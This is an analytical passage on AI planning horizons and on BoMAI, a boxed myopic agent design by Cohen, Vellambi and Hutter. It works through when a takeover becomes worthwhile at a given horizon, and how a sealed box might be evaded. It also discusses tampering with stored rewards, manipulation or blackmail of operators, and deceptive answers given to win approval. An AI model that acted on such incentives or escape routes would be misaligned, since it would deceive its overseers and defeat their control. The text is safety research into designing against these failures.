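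$$V_h(s)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma V_{h-1}(s')\big]\le\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma V_h(s')\big]$$

The inequality holds because an extra step can't lower the total when no reward is negative. If we apply it again at $s'$ and at every later state, the right-hand side becomes the reward that the replanning agent collects. The agent therefore collects at least the value of its first $h$-step plan, which is within $\gamma^h$ of the best possible value. If rewards range from $-1$ to $1$, the bound doubles because the range is twice as wide.

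The agent must discount rewards inside its window the same way as the people who score it. In Hutter's game from the first section, an agent that counted two cycles equally waited forever for a slightly larger prize. If it multiplies the second cycle's reward by 0.9, it stops waiting in cycle 4, because 0.75 now is worth more than $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. An agent with $\gamma=0.9$ and no cut-off also stops waiting in cycle 4. So the equal weights caused the endless waiting, and a two-cycle window was long enough.

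An agent can also do better by estimating the value of what comes after its window instead of treating it as worthless. A chess program does this when it evaluates the position at the end of its search. *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, 2022) describes a bound on the loss that is proportional to the error in this estimate and to $\gamma^H$, where $H$ is the length of the window. Chang calls the choice of estimate a critical issue and adds that the guarantee weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The estimate might come from people's judgement instead of the agent's own planning.

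Without such an estimate, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1% requires planning as far as the 1% horizon from the first section, which is 4,603 steps at $\gamma=0.999$. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* observes that windows this long defeat the purpose of planning in windows. It suggests extending the window in each situation only until the best first action stops changing. This would save a lot of computation, but a designer who wanted a short horizon for safety would still have to set a maximum.

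### Lifetime reward without discounting

People who run a factory or a laboratory usually care about what it produces in its tenth year, and may not want to discount it much. If they score the agent by its undiscounted total, no bound like $\gamma^h$ applies.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, construct an environment where limited lookahead earns nothing. The agent faces a series of junctions, each with a good path and a decoy. Both paths pay nothing for $k$ steps. At step $k+1$ the good path pays the maximum reward and the decoy pays nothing, and both then lead to the next junction. An agent that looks $k$ steps ahead sees two equal paths. Its tie-breaking rule favours the decoy, so it takes the decoy every time. Over an episode of $H$ steps, it loses

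$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. In an episode of 1,001 steps, an agent that looks 9 steps ahead misses 100 rewards and one that looks 99 steps ahead misses 10. Both finish with zero.

This is consistent with the discounted bound. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $k=99$, if the series of junctions never ends, the missed rewards are all the reward available in the environment, but they are worth about 0.6% of a perfect score, well below the limit of 37%.

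The agent would choose the decoy under any tie-breaking rule if the decoy gave an immediate reward of 0.01. An agent can also fail this way when rewards are frequent. Suppose an agent with a moving window of 100 steps can earn 0.1 per step, or nothing for 100 steps and then 1 per step. It chooses 0.1 at every step because the larger reward always lies just outside its window. Over a million steps, it collects 100,000 units instead of 999,900.

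Wang and colleagues also tested how short-sighted choices affect a language model's accuracy. The model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, answered questions by moving step by step through a graph of facts that always contained a route to the answer. They changed only how the model chose its next step. When it took the step with the highest immediate score, accuracy fell quickly as the questions required more steps. Keeping several partial routes open helped only a little. When it simulated later steps before choosing, accuracy fell more slowly.

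Much of the performance loss came from the first choice. The methods performed equally well when the model was forced to start correctly, and all failed when it was forced to start with an attractive wrong step. This is good evidence that choosing by immediate scores causes agents to fail at long tasks even when they have the information they need. The evidence is weaker for agents that must also learn how their environment works, since this model was given the graph.

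### Software experiments with short-sighted agents

An agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to explore, and the rewards of exploration often come late. In another maze demonstration in *AIXIjs*, an approximate AIXI starts by assigning equal probability to every possible location of the reward dispenser. It explores most of the area near the entrance, then goes deeper into the maze and leaves some nearby tiles unchecked. In a caption, the thesis attributes this to the agent's limited foresight.

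Another agent in the same maze always acts on the simplest hypothesis that it hasn't yet ruled out. It checks the tiles row by row, and it earned significantly more than the first agent when the dispenser was near the entrance and paid out every time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the thesis attributes the first agent's lower reward partly to its starting beliefs, which put a lot of probability on distant parts of the maze. When the dispenser paid out only 75% of the time, the second agent did badly. It never left the first tile it checked, because a tile that paid nothing might still have been the dispenser.

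In the other maze experiments, horizon length mattered surprisingly little. On many layouts the agent could manage with a horizon of only two steps, by moving towards whichever neighbouring tile looked most promising. A longer horizon was also hard to use because the planner typically sampled only 600 possible futures, while five possible actions give 15,625 sequences of six actions and about 244 million sequences of twelve. Lengthening the horizon without adding samples barely changed the results.

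Some agents pick one hypothesis at random and act on it for a whole horizon. A longer horizon lets such an agent reach more distant tiles, but also makes it spend longer on each wrong hypothesis. If the hypothesis places the dispenser too far away to reach within the horizon, the agent does nothing useful until it picks again.

Foresight mattered much more in the task from an earlier section where the agent can take a reward of 4 at almost every step or wait six steps for 1,000. *AIXIjs* reports that an agent that knew the environment found the best policy with a horizon of six steps or more and a much worse one with anything shorter. Even with a long enough horizon, the agent overlooked the distant reward under some search settings, so the nominal horizon is an upper limit on how far ahead such an agent looks.

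In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tried geometric discounting and two other kinds in this task.

| Discounting | What the agent did | Total reward over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ of 0.4 or less | Took 4 at almost every step | 792 |
| Geometric, γ of 0.6 or more | Always waited for 1,000 | 33,000 |
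| Hyperbolic, with its parameter at 1.8 | Kept planning to wait, but took 4 each time | 792 |
| Power, with step t weighted by $t^{-1.01}$ | Took 4 at first, then mixed the two, then always waited | 15,412 |

At every step, the hyperbolic agent planned to take the small reward once more and then go for the large one. Like the agent with a moving window in Hutter's game, it never carried out its plan, and it earned no more than the most short-sighted geometric agents. The agent with power discounting, which becomes more far-sighted with age, took the small rewards for about 100 steps and finished with a little under half of the best total.

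The totals reliably show how much reward each kind of behaviour loses in this task, but the reported settings at which the behaviour changed are unreliable. For hyperbolic discounting, Lamont and colleagues report that agents waited when the parameter was above 1.8. In their formula, though, a higher parameter means steeper discounting, which should make an agent less willing to wait. The result for power discounting doesn't fit its formula either. At the first step, the formula makes the large reward worth about 164 and a run of small ones about 10, so an exact planner would have waited from the beginning. The software may have used different formulas from the printed ones.

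### A starting belief that makes every policy optimal

All of these agents had sensible starting beliefs, but AIXI's starting beliefs depend on the reference machine used to measure the length of its programs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that if AIXI ignores all rewards after some step $m$, some reference machine makes every policy optimal. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The paper calls the resulting beliefs the *indifference prior*.

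In the simplest case, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Every program on the altered machine begins with a string of $m$ bits. If bit $k$ is 1, the machine swaps the two actions at step $k$ before passing the agent's choice to the rest of the program. All $2^m$ strings have equal weight. So for every program in which action 0 leads to a reward at one of the first $m$ steps, another program of the same length gives that reward for action 1. AIXI averages over all programs, so its predictions for those steps don't depend on its actions, and rewards after step $m$ don't count.

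Experience doesn't help the agent, because each bit is independent of the others. Finding out that the machine swapped the actions at step 1 gives no information about step 2.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this machine is unnatural. Even its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, and the designer has to build it for a particular $m$. A lifetime of ten steps adds only ten bits to each program, but a lifetime of a million steps adds a million, which makes the machine very strange. Leike also notes in his thesis that the theorem no longer holds if the agent counts rewards beyond step $m$ and the machine stays the same. An agent with a moving window would stop being indifferent once its window extended past step $m$.

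A long horizon does not always correct bad starting beliefs. Leike and Hutter describe another prior, which they call dogmatic, under which AIXI expects zero reward forever if it departs from a chosen policy. AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects a reasonable reward from doing so, and therefore never learns that this belief is false. This can happen at any horizon, provided the chosen policy is computable. The result is stronger with a fixed lifetime, because for any policy, including doing nothing or seizing control at once, there is a prior that makes it the only optimal policy until the lifetime ends.

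The indifference prior shows that the bound of $\gamma^h$ is less reassuring for AIXI than for AIμ, which knows its environment. The bound limits AIXI's loss as measured by its own predictions, and if those predictions are wrong, its actual loss can be far larger. This doesn't show that an ordinary short-sighted AIXI would be useless.

### Hutter's doubts about bounded horizons

Hutter dislikes building a limit on foresight into a theory that is supposed to cover every task. In his view, a discount factor only replaces an arbitrary lifetime with an arbitrary time scale of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age removes the fixed time scale. He thinks this might serve all practical needs, but he is still uncomfortable with imposing such a restriction "from the very beginning".

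Hutter illustrates the effect of a short horizon with chess, where the only reward is for winning. An agent whose horizon is much longer than a typical game plays as well as one that counts all future rewards. An agent that counts only the next reward plays very badly. Hutter expects it would still play badly if it were rewarded for the number of pieces on the board, because it would take a piece without seeing that it was about to lose its queen.

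He prefers to give the reward at step $k$ a weight of $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $k$. Some enormous numbers have very short programs, so a few extremely distant steps keep a noticeable weight, and the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. A designer who wanted a greedier agent could still get one by making later rewards smaller. For safety, this is the wrong default, because the agent is far-sighted unless the designer corrects that through the rewards.

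An agent with an unlimited lifetime may postpone its reward forever, as in Hutter's game from the first section, so he doesn't conclude that a longer horizon is always better. In another example, an agent earns $l$ days of holiday by working $\sqrt l$ days in a row, with a reward of 1 for each day off and nothing for work. If it lives 110 days, it does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. With no limit on its lifetime, it never stops working, although working two days and taking four off would earn it an average reward of 2/3 per day.

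He is unsure how much this matters in practice. He considers it possible that any simple and sufficiently large horizon would do, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ steps, a number with almost 20,000 digits, but also that the choice of horizon will prove to be a central problem in planning. The choice is already central for designers who want to restrict the horizon for safety.

### When a shorter horizon works better

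The bounds so far are for an agent that plans with an accurate model of its environment. An agent that has to estimate the model from limited data may do better by planning fewer steps ahead. If each step of its prediction has an independent 95% chance of being right, a 20-step prediction has a 36% chance of being right throughout, and a plan that depends on the last predicted step will often fail.

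In 2015, Jiang and colleagues analysed this problem for an agent that estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state, treats the estimates as true, and plans with a discount factor $\gamma$. They evaluated the resulting policy in the real environment with a higher factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. With a lower $\gamma$, the agent gives less weight to later rewards that count towards its score, but it also relies less on long chains of uncertain predictions. The best $\gamma$ balances these two sources of loss, and with little data it can be well below $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. *POMRL* (2022) restates this result and extends it to an agent that learns a series of related tasks.

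The best horizon gets longer as the agent gathers more data. In simulations that estimated the model of each task from 5, 10, 20 or 50 samples, more samples led to a lower loss and a higher best discount factor. With unlimited data, errors in the model no longer cause any loss, so a shorter horizon has no advantage.

*HaM-World* (2026) finds a similar pattern in simulated control tasks. It kept a trained world-model fixed and changed only how many steps ahead the agent planned. The agent replanned from a real observation at every step. Its normal horizon was 6 steps, and the best horizon was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks. At 20 steps, the agent performed better than at 6 on only one task, balancing a pole on a cart. Performance on the other three fell by 8.8% to 85.8%, while planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

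The best horizon can also vary between situations. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent to estimate how quickly its model's errors build up around each state. The agent then plans further ahead where the model is reliable. It learned significantly more efficiently than the comparison methods.

In these cases, a designer who shortens the horizon for safety may lose no performance or even gain some. This favours short horizons for systems with poor models, but it doesn't apply to AIXI. The agents in Jiang's analysis treat one estimated model as the truth. AIXI weighs all its world-models by their probability, so ignoring rewards that count never improves its expected performance under its own beliefs. In trained systems, the advantage is also temporary, because an agent with a more accurate model can make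 better use of a long horizon. Such an agent can also plan a takeover more reliably. The performance lost by keeping the horizon short is therefore likely to grow along with the danger of lengthening it.

### The range of safe and useful horizons

A horizon is useful if it is long enough for the agent to do its work, and safe if it is too short for a takeover to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step from routine work. It could instead start a project that pays nothing for 20 steps and then 0.9 per step. An agent that counts $m$ steps equally starts the project when

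$$0.9\,(m-20)>0.1\,m,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad m>22.5$$

It therefore needs a horizon of at least 23 steps.

Once the project yields a reward of 0.9 per step, the agent could attempt a takeover that yields nothing for $k$ steps and then 1 per step. If success is certain, the takeover is worthwhile when the horizon $m$ is above $10k$, as in the threshold model. If a takeover takes 100 steps, the agent has no reason to attempt it at any horizon up to 1,000, so the designer can choose any horizon from 23 to 1,000. If a more skilled agent needs only 2 steps, the limit falls to 20, and no horizon is both long enough for the project and short enough to be safe.

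The limit is lower before the project begins, because the agent would give up less by choosing a takeover. At that point the takeover is better than the project when

$$m-k>0.9\,(m-20),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad m>10k-180$$

| Steps a takeover needs | Highest safe horizon once the project pays | Highest safe horizon at the start that still allows the project |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 820 |
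| 50 | 500 | 320 |
| 30 | 300 | 120 |
| 21 | 210 | 30 |
| 20 | 200 | None |
| 2 | 20 | None |

There is no safe range at the start if the takeover takes no longer than the project. The takeover then yields a larger reward at least as early, so any agent far-sighted enough to start the project would rather take over. This also holds for discounting agents. With a 100-step takeover, a discounting agent will start the project if $\gamma$ is above 0.896, and will prefer the takeover only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9987. With a 20-step takeover, it prefers the takeover at every $\gamma$ at which it would otherwise start the project.

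Greater skill might speed up honest work too. If the project and the takeover both become ten times faster, they take 2 and 10 steps, and the safe range at the start runs from 3 to 82 steps. A horizon of 500 steps, which was safe before, is now too long. The designer would have to notice the improvement and shorten the horizon before the agent acted on it. Limiting the length of each episode doesn't stop an agent from becoming more skilled, since it may keep learning from one episode to the next.

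A longer horizon can be safer if the takeover might fail. Suppose the takeover takes only 2 steps but has a 20% chance of leaving the agent with nothing. At the start, the agent expects $0.8\,(m-2)$ from the takeover and $0.9\,(m-20)$ from the project. It prefers the takeover at every horizon from 23 to 163 steps and the project at every horizon above 164, because the project's higher expected reward per step eventually makes up for its later start. Once the project yields 0.9 per step, an 80% chance of success is too low for the agent to prefer the takeover at any horizon.

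The work people want done determines how much of this range a designer can use. A 20-step project needs a horizon of only 23, which leaves plenty of room if a takeover is slow. A project that takes 1,000 steps to yield 0.9 needs a horizon of at least 1,126, which is above the 1,000 steps at which an agent earning 0.9 would attempt a 100-step takeover. Carlsmith thinks short-sighted systems would be less worrying, but he expects demand for agents that pursue long-term objectives because people have many such objectives. Unless people can do the long-term planning, a developer that keeps its agents' horizons short leaves long-term projects to any competitor that doesn't.

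## Sealed episodes: the boxed myopic agent

A horizon measured in steps can become unsafe when the agent learns to act faster. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose an agent whose horizon ends when a door opens instead. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward of the current episode. By the time the operator can act on anything BoMAI wrote, BoMAI has already received all of that reward. Cohen et al. call an agent *unambitious* if it has no instrumental reason to affect the outside world, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, BoMAI very probably becomes unambitious in the long run.

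### The room and the door

At each of the $m$ steps in an episode, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave early, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again. The computer has no connection to the outside world.

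This arrangement needs both the isolation and the short horizon. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent earns 0.9 per step. If it persuaded the operator to leave and rig the reward system, it would lose 30 units of reward in the current episode and gain an extra 10 in every later one. A sealed agent that counted reward from more than three later episodes would benefit from this. BoMAI counts none, so it would only lose the 30 units.

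Suppose an episodic agent has an internet connection and can seize control of its reward in 5 steps. In the threshold model, this is worthwhile whenever more than 50 steps remain, so the agent has an incentive to do it in the first half of the episode. In the sealed room, the agent can't begin an outside plan until the door opens, so however skilled it becomes, the delay is longer than the rest of the episode and there is no reward left to gain.

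| | Counts later episodes too | Counts only the current episode |
|---|---|---|
| Connected to the world | Gains from a takeover that pays off within its horizon | Gains from a takeover that pays off before the episode ends |
| Sealed until the episode ends | Gains from using the operator to raise later rewards | Gains nothing from outside power |

BoMAI may still seek power inside the room, where the operator is the obvious target.

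The room has to block every way of sending information out. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, with a Faraday cage to stop radio signals. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They think a nation or a large company could afford this, and that the operator's job would be safer than coal mining.

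In a forum thread, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), Cohen paid prizes for criticism of an early version of the design. One commenter wouldn't trust any such box with a superintelligent AI, because it might know physics that people don't. Cohen replied that there are extremely likely no unknown ways for a person or computer with limited energy to transmit information. The commenter also thought that the real protection came from the operator being easier to manipulate than the walls were to get through, so making the operator harder to manipulate would give the agent more reason to look for another way out. Cohen disagreed about the source of the protection but accepted that the design isn't safe if the box leaks.

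### Planning for one episode, learning from all of them

Like AIXI, BoMAI gives each of its world-models a weight $w$ and updates the weights as its history grows. But at the start of episode $i$, it picks the most probable world-model $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ and plans with that model alone:

$$\hat\nu^{(i)}\in\arg\max_{\nu}\,w(\nu\mid h_{<i}),\qquad \pi_i^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}\!\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\,\Big|\,h_{<i}\right]$$

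The sum covers only the rewards of episode $i$, but the history $h_{<i}$ contains every earlier episode. BoMAI therefore learns from earlier episodes but maximizes reward only in the current one. If operators give low rewards for a certain kind of answer in episode 7, BoMAI can avoid it in episode 8, but it won't give up any reward in episode 7 to get more in episode 8.

A commenter in the forum thread asked whether the agent in episode 117 might still cooperate with itself in episodes 116 and 118, each expecting the others to reciprocate. Cohen answered that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist, so it considers only what its actions cause, and helping a later episode causes no reward in the current one.

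Because such a short-sighted agent has little reason to explore, Cohen and colleagues take exploration out of its planning. Before each episode, a random draw decides whether a human *mentor*, a different person from the operator, will choose all the actions. The probability is

$$p_{\text{exp}}=\min\{1,\;\eta\cdot\text{IG}\}$$

Here IG is the *expected information gain*, which is how much BoMAI expects a mentor-led episode to change its beliefs about the world and the mentor's policy. The designer chooses the constant $\eta$. With $\eta=2$, the mentor leads 20% of the time when the expected gain is 0.1, and always when it is 0.5 or more.

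In the thread, Cohen explained that he wanted a person to do the exploring because an agent that explored out of curiosity would have to try killing everyone to check that this didn't bring a high reward.

### What BoMAI learns to do

The performance theorems assume that BoMAI gives some positive starting weight to the true environment $\mu$ and to the mentor's true policy $\pi^h$. Its starting uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the weights, must also be finite. The first theorem limits exploration:

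$$\mathbb E\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_{\text{exp}}^2\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,\text{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

The proof uses the fact that BoMAI can't learn more in total than it was uncertain about at the start. An episode's expected information gain is at least $p_{\text{exp}}$ times IG, which is at least $p_{\text{exp}}^2/\eta$, so the sum of $p_{\text{exp}}^2$ over all episodes must be finite.

The mentor's share of episodes therefore shrinks towards zero, but the mentor may never stop leading episodes altogether. If the probability fell as $i^{-0.6}$, for example, the mentor would lead about 626 of the first million episodes, and the total would grow without limit. The bound can also be enormous. If the truth has a combined starting weight of $2^{-100}$ and $\eta\,\text{Ent}(w)=1$, the bound allows the mentor to lead all of the first $10^{30}$ episodes. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing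 the mentor once people are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, which gives up the guarantee of further improvement.

Two more theorems concern prediction. With probability 1, the chosen world-model's predictions for the coming episode approach the true probabilities, both for the mentor's policy and for BoMAI's own plan. They needn't become accurate for actions that neither would take. The fourth theorem follows from these two:

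$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\;\Big[V^{\text{BoMAI}}_\mu(h_{<i})-V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_{<i})\Big]\ge 0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

$V$ is the expected reward for the episode. BoMAI picks a plan whose $V$ under its world-model is at least as high as that of the mentor's policy. Once the model predicts $V$ accurately for both, the plan's true $V$ is also at least as high as the mentor's, up to a margin that shrinks to zero.

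Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence, and they expect BoMAI to do far better because people don't learn everything they could from their observations. Given enough data about cancer, it might propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor knew little about the subject. That is plausible for an ideal reasoner, but the theorem guarantees only that BoMAI will match its mentor. Nobody could run BoMAI as defined, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

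### A reward stored in silicon

The argument that outside power is useless assumes that an episode's reward can't change once the episode is over. But the computer stores the reward in a memory cell, and someone could alter the cell later. BoMAI might therefore consider two world-models, one in which its reward is the number the operator types and another in which it is the number the memory cell eventually holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the history perfectly.

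An agent that planned with the memory-cell model would have a reason to affect the outside world. In a 100-step episode, it might expect 90 units of reward from honest work and 100 if the operator later set the stored rewards to the maximum. If it thought a certain speech had a 30% chance of persuading the operator to do this, it would give up to 4.3 units of honest reward to make the speech. The sealed room can't prevent this, because the operator would change the rewards after the door opens.

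This is a new version of the conflict between the distal and proximal hypotheses about a reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with no path from outside power to reward doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because the agent plans with its own model of the world.

Planning with a single world-model helps here because BoMAI ignores the memory-cell model unless it is the most probable one. Suppose the memory-cell model has a probability of 1% and tampering is sure to work. An agent that averaged over both models, as AIXI does, would still give up about 0.1 units of reward for the tampering plan, and it would accept any such plan that sacrificed no reward. The remaining task is to ensure that the memory-cell model is eventually not the most probable.

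### A penalty on memory

Cohen and colleagues do this through the starting weights. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, it reads actions, outputs observations and rewards, and can use a work tape of only $\ell$ cells. Between episodes, it can't output anything, but it can use a second work tape of unlimited length.

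A model in which reward is what the operator types only has to track the room during an episode, and a closed room has a limited number of possible states. It can compute what happened outside after the episode ends. The memory-cell model has to compute what the operator will do after leaving before it can output the reward for a step, so it has to represent part of the outside world on the short tape.

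The starting weight of a model is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\beta=0.5$, needing 20 extra cells makes a model about a million times less probable at the start. At $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $10^{20}$.

The 2019 paper left the rest of the weighting open. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, specify it fully. Their measure of space is $\ell+\log_2 S$, where $S$ is the number of internal states of the machine, because doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell of memory. The weight is

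$$w\;\propto\;\frac{1}{S^2N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S}$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states. They also prove that these weights have finite entropy, as the performance theorems require.

The safety proof has three steps. First, the chosen world-model eventually becomes accurate, to within any margin $\varepsilon$, about everything that will happen under BoMAI's actual behaviour. Second, with a probability that approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0, the chosen model eventually uses no more space than the true one. Third, the proof assumes that if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, every world-model that is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ but not benign uses more space than the true one (the *Space Requirements Assumption*).

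A *benign* world-model is one whose predicted reward matches some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The number that the operator types is such a feature, whereas the later content of the memory cell isn't. If the chosen model were accurate but not benign, it would have to use more space than the true one, which the second step rules out. This gives the eventual benignity theorem:

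$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P\big[\text{from some episode on, every chosen world-model is benign}\big]=1$$

For any particular $\beta$, the probability may be less than 1. The second step bounds the chance of failure by comparing starting weights. If the true model outweighs all the models that need more space by a factor of 1,000, the chance that one of them keeps returning to first place is less than 0.1%.

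This can require an extreme penalty. Suppose the weight is $\beta^\ell$ times a factor for the machine, and this factor is $2^{-100}$ for the true model. Reaching 0.1% then requires a $\beta$ below about $8\times10^{-34}$, so one extra cell counts against a model as much as 110 extra bits of program. If an accurate model needed 1,000 more cells than a crude one, BoMAI would need about 110,000 bits of evidence to prefer the accurate one. A milder penalty might work just as well, since the proof gives only a sufficient condition, but the designer couldn't tell from the theorem.

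### Before the limit

The theorem doesn't specify the episode after which BoMAI is safe, and one ambitious episode before then might be enough to cause a catastrophe. For this period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument, which they describe as "hand-waving". They argue that BoMAI should learn very early that it receives no reward after the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this several times. It should learn this well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans in the outside world, which it never observes directly. The argument is convincing for plans that need the door to open while BoMAI is still collecting rewards. It is less convincing for the memory cell, because the agent can accept that the episode is over and still expect that someone might change the record.

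Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the forum thread that a proof about the limit didn't need a way to exclude the memory-cell model. A wrong model loses probability whenever it leads the agent to act on a false prediction, so this can happen only a finite number of times, and the proof need only cover the agent's behavior after the last time. Cohen replied that he wanted a result that didn't depend on the agent trying dangerous plans first.

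Christiano is right about what the theorem strictly guarantees, and the published version also holds only in the limit. The memory penalty is still useful because it gives a reason to expect good behaviour without trial and error. But the strength of that reason at the start depends on $\beta$ and on how much extra space a dangerous model needs. Nobody knows that amount or the right value of $\beta$.

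The design changed a lot in response to the thread. The first version penalized computing time and included an antechamber that could give the departing operator amnesia. Christiano noticed that a world-model could largely escape the time penalty by calculating many episodes' predictions in advance and storing them in a table. Cohen conceded this and changed the weights, then replaced the time penalty with the memory penalty. A table on the unlimited tape is useless during an episode, because the machine can't move along that tape until the episode ends. The memory penalty also removed the need for the antechamber and for two earlier assumptions.

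Other commenters worried about world-models with aims of their own. One imagined a model that predicts honestly for anything the mentor might do, but reports low rewards for every other action except those it wants BoMAI to take. As long as those actions turn out as predicted, no evidence would count against the model. Cohen answered that a model choosing these actions for their outside effects would have to calculate those effects, which the penalty discourages, and that a model choosing them for any other reason would have no outside aims. This reply is weaker for the published version, where a model can do the calculation between episodes on an unlimited tape and is penalized only for the cells that hold the result.

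### The evidence and the intact computer

The Space Requirements Assumption rests on the intuition that modelling a room and part of the world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. To test this, Cohen and colleagues used a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of small simulated tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the neural-network agents that scored above the median and found the one with the smallest network, measured by its widest layer. They compared this width with the number of variables that describe the task.

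The widths tended to grow with the size of the task. A pendulum described by 3 numbers needed a width of 8, and a walking robot described by 24 numbers needed 400. But a harder course for the same kind of robot, also described by 24 numbers, needed 1,600, so the width depends on difficulty as well as size. Several of these networks belong to agents that choose actions without predicting their environment.

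The 2021 version moves this evidence from an appendix into the main text but adds no new data. Cohen and colleagues present it as only a proof of concept and suggest comparing a task with a larger one that fully contains it, which would match the assumption more closely. Even a good result would not establish the assumption, which covers every possible accurate world-model, including strange ones that no experimenter would think to test. A single exception that used little space could invalidate the proof.

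The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" notes that all results in computer science rely on this assumption, but it matters more here because an agent acting on the memory-cell model would have reason to seek tampering. If an operator altered the stored rewards, BoMAI's history would contain the altered values and would therefore support the memory-cell model. Christiano's point that wrong models lose probability would then no longer help. The assumption also covers the counter that ends each episode.

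### Convincing answers and true ones

Even with a perfect world-model, BoMAI gives the answer it expects to earn the most reward from the operator, which isn't always the true one. Suppose the operator would give 0.7 for the correct solution to a problem and 0.95 for an attractive but false one. BoMAI would give the false one. If people discover the mistake a week later, any loss of reward falls outside the episode, so BoMAI didn't count it when choosing its answer. The short horizon removes the incentive that a far-sighted adviser would have to protect its reputation.

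The door creates a similar problem. Wei Dai, another commenter in the thread, imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, the operator will leave, and BoMAI will get nothing for the rest of the episode. With 60 steps left at a reward of 0.9 each, an honest answer would lose it 54 units of reward. A simple remedy, also from the thread, is to have the operator enter one total reward for the episode.

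Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive the operator but don't consider this dangerous, because people can notice the failure and adjust the design. If a solution turns out to be wrong, the operators start the next episode knowing more about the problem. When BoMAI proposes a new solution, they can use another episode to ask for the best argument against it. BoMAI doesn't defend its earlier answer, because that answer can no longer earn it any reward.

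Wei Dai objected that the criticism is also text written to win approval, so the operators would need a criticism of the criticism, and so on in a rapidly growing tree of arguments. He also estimated a more than 90% chance that the best strategy in a long enough episode would be something like hypnosis, or talking the operator into a world view that makes them generous to the AI. The operator might then leave the room and spread these ideas, a side effect that BoMAI would neither intend nor avoid.

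Cohen replied that an effect as unusual as human extinction is unlikely when nothing is aiming at it, and that few people with a strange new conviction could take over the world. He suggested adding a second person to watch the operator for signs of manipulation, whose only power would be to end the episode. Wei Dai answered that repeated adjustments are also risky, because each one blocks a known form of manipulation and leaves the agent to find another. If each new form had a 1% chance of being catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 attempts would be almost 40%.

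Cohen's reply makes an accidental takeover seem unlikely, but Wei Dai was mainly worried about persuasive bad ideas that limit what humanity can achieve, and these could do harm without anyone seizing power. The benignity theorem doesn't address this risk because it concerns what BoMAI has an incentive to bring about, not what its words might cause. Shorter episodes and messages would leave less room for manipulation, as Wei Dai noted, but also for useful answers.

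Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to cancel the threat afterwards. They reply that BoMAI can affect the world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This wouldn't help if the operator carried out a harmful plan without recognising the danger, although BoMAI would gain nothing from hiding such a plan in its answers.

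Christiano raised the practical problem that people who rely on answers that merely look good may fall behind rivals whose AI advisers have fewer restrictions. The 2021 version adds two variants meant to produce correct answers.

One proposal puts a debate in the box. Two agents argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and the operator picks the winner. Without a box, either agent could gain by taking over the world and settling the debate in its own favour. In the sealed room, both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that a false argument will rarely survive an opponent just as capable of finding its flaws. In the thread, Cohen and Wei Dai were unsure whether this would hold if one agent could manipulate the operator faster than the other could warn the operator.

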